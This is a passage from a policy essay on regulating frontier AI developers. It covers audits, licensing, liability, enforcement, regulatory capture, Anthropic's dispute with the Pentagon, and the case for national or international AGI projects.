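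### Audits

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire auditors to check what they disclose. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

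The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. If a framework lets managers release any model whose risk they consider acceptable, and they record that judgement before releasing a dangerous model, the auditor could still find that they followed the framework. But audits would make it harder for a company to publish a strict framework and ignore it.

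California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets developers choose whether to be audited. The enacted text requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising independent auditors (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier version would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Under the final version, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. Newsom also signed a bill to create a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

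The US government has so far relied on a promise from the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company might fear angering the president more than a $1 million fine, but that gives one president power over the companies without giving the public a rule. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei himself writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

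### Licences and powers to block

From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives New York's rule). Both states word this like a licensing requirement, but it works more like registration. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and officials cannot refuse it on the grounds that they think a model is dangerous. In Illinois, a company that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

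New York came closer to a real limit in June 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban.

The European Union can block a model. Besides imposing duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks, the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or 200 times the largest fine for a single violation in New York. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

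Even so, the Commission can't stop a company from building frontier models. The Act does not cover military uses, or research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An American company could therefore train a more capable model, use it at home to build the next one, and sell neither in Europe. It would lose European customers but could keep competing at the frontier.

In his June essay, Amodei asks for the US government to have the power to block AI models, under a system based on aviation safety. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He also wants protection against political favouritism. The narrow scope would make abuse easier to challenge in court, but regulators might be unable to act on a danger nobody had foreseen. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly had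 this problem with its own framework, with nearly all the work going into rules that turned out to matter little while large risks were missing from the list.

Congress has not enacted his proposal or the bill to ban superintelligence, and neither the state laws nor the White House accord can stop a developer from building frontier AI.

### Liability

Liability depends less on legislators predicting the danger. Someone harmed by a model can sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care, and a court decides after the harm what care was reasonable.

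Courts have also faced a version of the replaceability argument. In 1920, Minnesota's Supreme Court considered a case in which a fire started by a railway engine might have merged with another before burning a man's property. It held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material cause of the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. The court's reasoning is close to Parfit's about the two gunmen. It suggests that a developer whose model was used by a criminal gang can't escape responsibility just by showing that the gang could have used a competitor's, though it doesn't settle that case.

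Liability's main weakness is that it applies after the harm, when the company may be unable to pay. Courts also can't easily award damages for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. So liability gives a developer good reasons to prevent a $10 million accident, but much weaker reasons to prevent one that would bankrupt it many times over.

Legislators can also weaken liability. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed giving AI companies immunity from civil suits in some cases. She said Greg Brockman of OpenAI agreed with her about the bill. California's SB 53, by contrast, leaves all other legal duties in place, so a company that meets the law's disclosure rules can still lose a negligence case.

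### How a binding law changes the excuse

A law that made every developer more careful would weaken the argument for having an especially careful one. In the earlier break-even example, the careful developer could add up to five percentage points to its rivals' 30% risk before it did more harm than good. If a law cut the rivals' risk to 20%, that limit would fall to about 1.7 points.

A safety-bound developer deserves credit if it campaigns for a strong law, because such a law would remove part of its own justification for building frontier AI. If it resists such a law, people may reasonably suspect that it wants to compete for reasons other than safety.

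SB 53 already rules out one form of the replaceability argument. It does not count the risk from information that a model gives out if people can get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model these companies build. A developer can therefore argue that a terrorist could have found the information in a library, but not that he could have asked a rival's chatbot, because then every company could excuse itself by pointing to another.

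A binding law also sets a minimum duty. Once developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a developer that hides one does wrong even if all its competitors hide theirs. But a company can obey the law and still deserve blame. In 1932, an American appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and had missed the weather forecasts. Most other tugs had no proper radios either, and no statute required tugs to carry them. The court still found the two tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

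Disclosure laws can increase a developer's blame for later harm. Suppose a company publishes the assessment the law requires, which identifies a serious chance that criminals will use its model against hospitals. The company releases the model anyway, and criminals use it to attack hospitals. The company has complied with its duty to publish, but its own report proves that it foresaw the harm.

### Rivals abroad and weak enforcement

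The calculation above assumes that the law applies to every rival. Suppose foreign developers account for half of the chance that someone else gets there first. If their risk stays at 30% while the law cuts domestic rivals' risk to 20%, the average is 25%, and the careful company can add about 3.3 points. A national law therefore removes some of the excuse, but less of it the closer the foreign rivals are.

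Freedom Bunker objects that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American laboratories. It says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model in November that ranked 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. If that is a fair measure, foreign rivals are an important exception. But one ranking is weak evidence of how far one country leads another, and the earlier estimates put China several months behind.

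State laws can apply to foreign companies in principle. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated in New York, wherever the company is based. But if a developer in Beijing releases an open model, it can reach New York in minutes, and the state's attorney general might never collect a fine. The state can't recall the copies either. Europe has more influence over companies that want to sell there, but none over a foreign military programme.

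Enforcement is also uncertain within the United States. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, so the duties can go unenforced if the attorney general is too busy or timid to act. Residents can't sue under the New York or Illinois acts. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. A later federal law could override the Illinois act, and California's SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law.

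A developer that believes its rivals are breaking the law can report them. It can't treat their violations as permission to do the same, any more than a driver may speed because the police rarely stop anyone. But a law that has no effect on the least careful companies is a weak reply to the argument that a careful developer must stay in the race.

### The charge of protecting large companies

Critics suspect that large companies support these laws because small ones could not afford to comply. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which happens when companies get the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to serve their own interests. Transformer reported that he also blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups.

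Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made the same charge against Amodei's call for a speed limit. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also said that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

The charge is weak against the current state laws. Their main duties apply only to companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations, and of those, only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework or face the main fines. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In Illinois, only large developers pay for the agency that administers the law. A start-up that makes videos with someone else's model would normally have none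 of these obligations.

The exemption may be too generous. If a well-funded company with no product, like Safe Superintelligence in 2025, trained a frontier model before it had any revenue, it would not have to publish a safety framework. A developer's revenue the year before does not change how dangerous its model is. California's legislature recognised that smaller developers might need regulation later, and it asked a state department to review the definitions every year.

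Le Pogam has a stronger case against licences. A new company can still compete if it has to write a report, but not if an official won't let it begin. Officials also need technical help, and many of the experts work for the companies they regulate. SB 813, for example, requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Those engineers may know which tests work, but their employers will prefer tests that their own models pass.

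A new company at the frontier can be as dangerous as an old one, so exempting all small companies would not solve this. A fairer licensing law would judge models by the same published standard, help newcomers pay for the tests, and let them appeal to a court. It could still concentrate the industry if few companies could meet the standard. That concentration may be acceptable if the danger is as great as the developers say, but the remaining companies would then need stricter supervision.

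Sacks's complaint about rules that differ from state to state has a narrower remedy. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's article, proposed that Congress pass a law on frontier safety and override state rules on that subject alone. The states have also tried to limit duplication by letting developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule, if officials approve one. According to Freedom Bunker, Mark Zuckerberg prefers that companies police themselves without asking permission or forming a cartel. That would avoid regulatory capture because there would be no regulator, but each developer would judge its own conduct.

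### When a government penalises restraint

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a real example of Le Pogam's worry about officials. The contract that Anthropic lost dated from July 2025 and was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded that the company allow any lawful use of its models, and Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

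On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. This also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was likely punishing the company illegally for its public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

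The government had a serious argument. Voters choose a president and a Congress, not Amodei, to decide how the country defends itself. A private supplier that could veto lawful military decisions would have a kind of power that critics of AI companies usually fear.

But the government could have defended that principle by buying models for the army from another company, which Anthropic was not trying to prevent. The phrase "any lawful use" also covers more than it seems to, because the law has not kept up with what AI can do. Amodei points out that American agencies can buy people's data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI could turn such data into detailed surveillance of millions of people before Congress has decided whether to allow it.

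Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department and said the agreement kept similar limits. Supporters of the replaceability argument could cite this as evidence that refusing a customer achieves little when a competitor is ready to serve it. But Anthropic's refusal made the disputed uses a public issue, one of the side effects Glover thought a refusal could have.

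The dispute also shows that a government can add to the risks a developer takes by setting limits. Such a developer already risks falling behind its rivals, and this one also risked losing customers because the government had declared it a danger. SB 53 would have been little help, because it does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Democratic authority gives a government good reason to set rules that bind all developers, but much weaker reason to punish one company for being stricter than those rules require.

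### A national project or an international one

Some people would take frontier AI away from private companies. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had already predicted that the US government would end up running such a project, because a start-up could not be trusted with superintelligence.

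A national project would stop American companies from racing one another. If it replaced all the private developers, nobody could defend a dangerous decision by pointing to a domestic rival. It could also guard its models better than private companies can, and elected politicians would be responsible for it. But it might persuade China that the two countries were in a race, and a government in a hurry can cut corners as easily as a company can. An agency that both builds the models and decides whether they are safe has the same conflict of interest as a private developer.

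In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed a single project. They thought that its effect on the race with China was unclear, but that it would concentrate power because rival developers would no longer check one another or the government. The Defense Department dispute supports their worry. Anthropic could refuse to supply the government because it was a separate company. The staff of a national project could object or resign, but they would have no model of their own to withhold.

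An international consortium would have a better claim to act for the people at risk. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and Brazil together have nearly a third of the world's population, and adding China would bring the total to about half. In 2023, three researchers proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI, with its members enforcing the ban on everyone else. This would remove most of the competitive pressure, but only if the important countries joined and inspectors could find secret projects.

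The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. A country that leads in AI would face the same suspicion if it asked others to stop first.

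Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging example. It began under temporary rules in 1964, with the United States holding about 61% of the shares, and launched its first satellite the following year. In 1971 its members agreed on permanent rules that reduced American control. A consortium for AI might start the same way, with a few countries and an unequal division of votes. The United States would have to accept that its share of the votes would fall, and the other members would have to trust it until that happened. But satellites were much easier to share than superintelligence would be, since a country that lost a vote on Intelsat's board did not have to fear for its survival.
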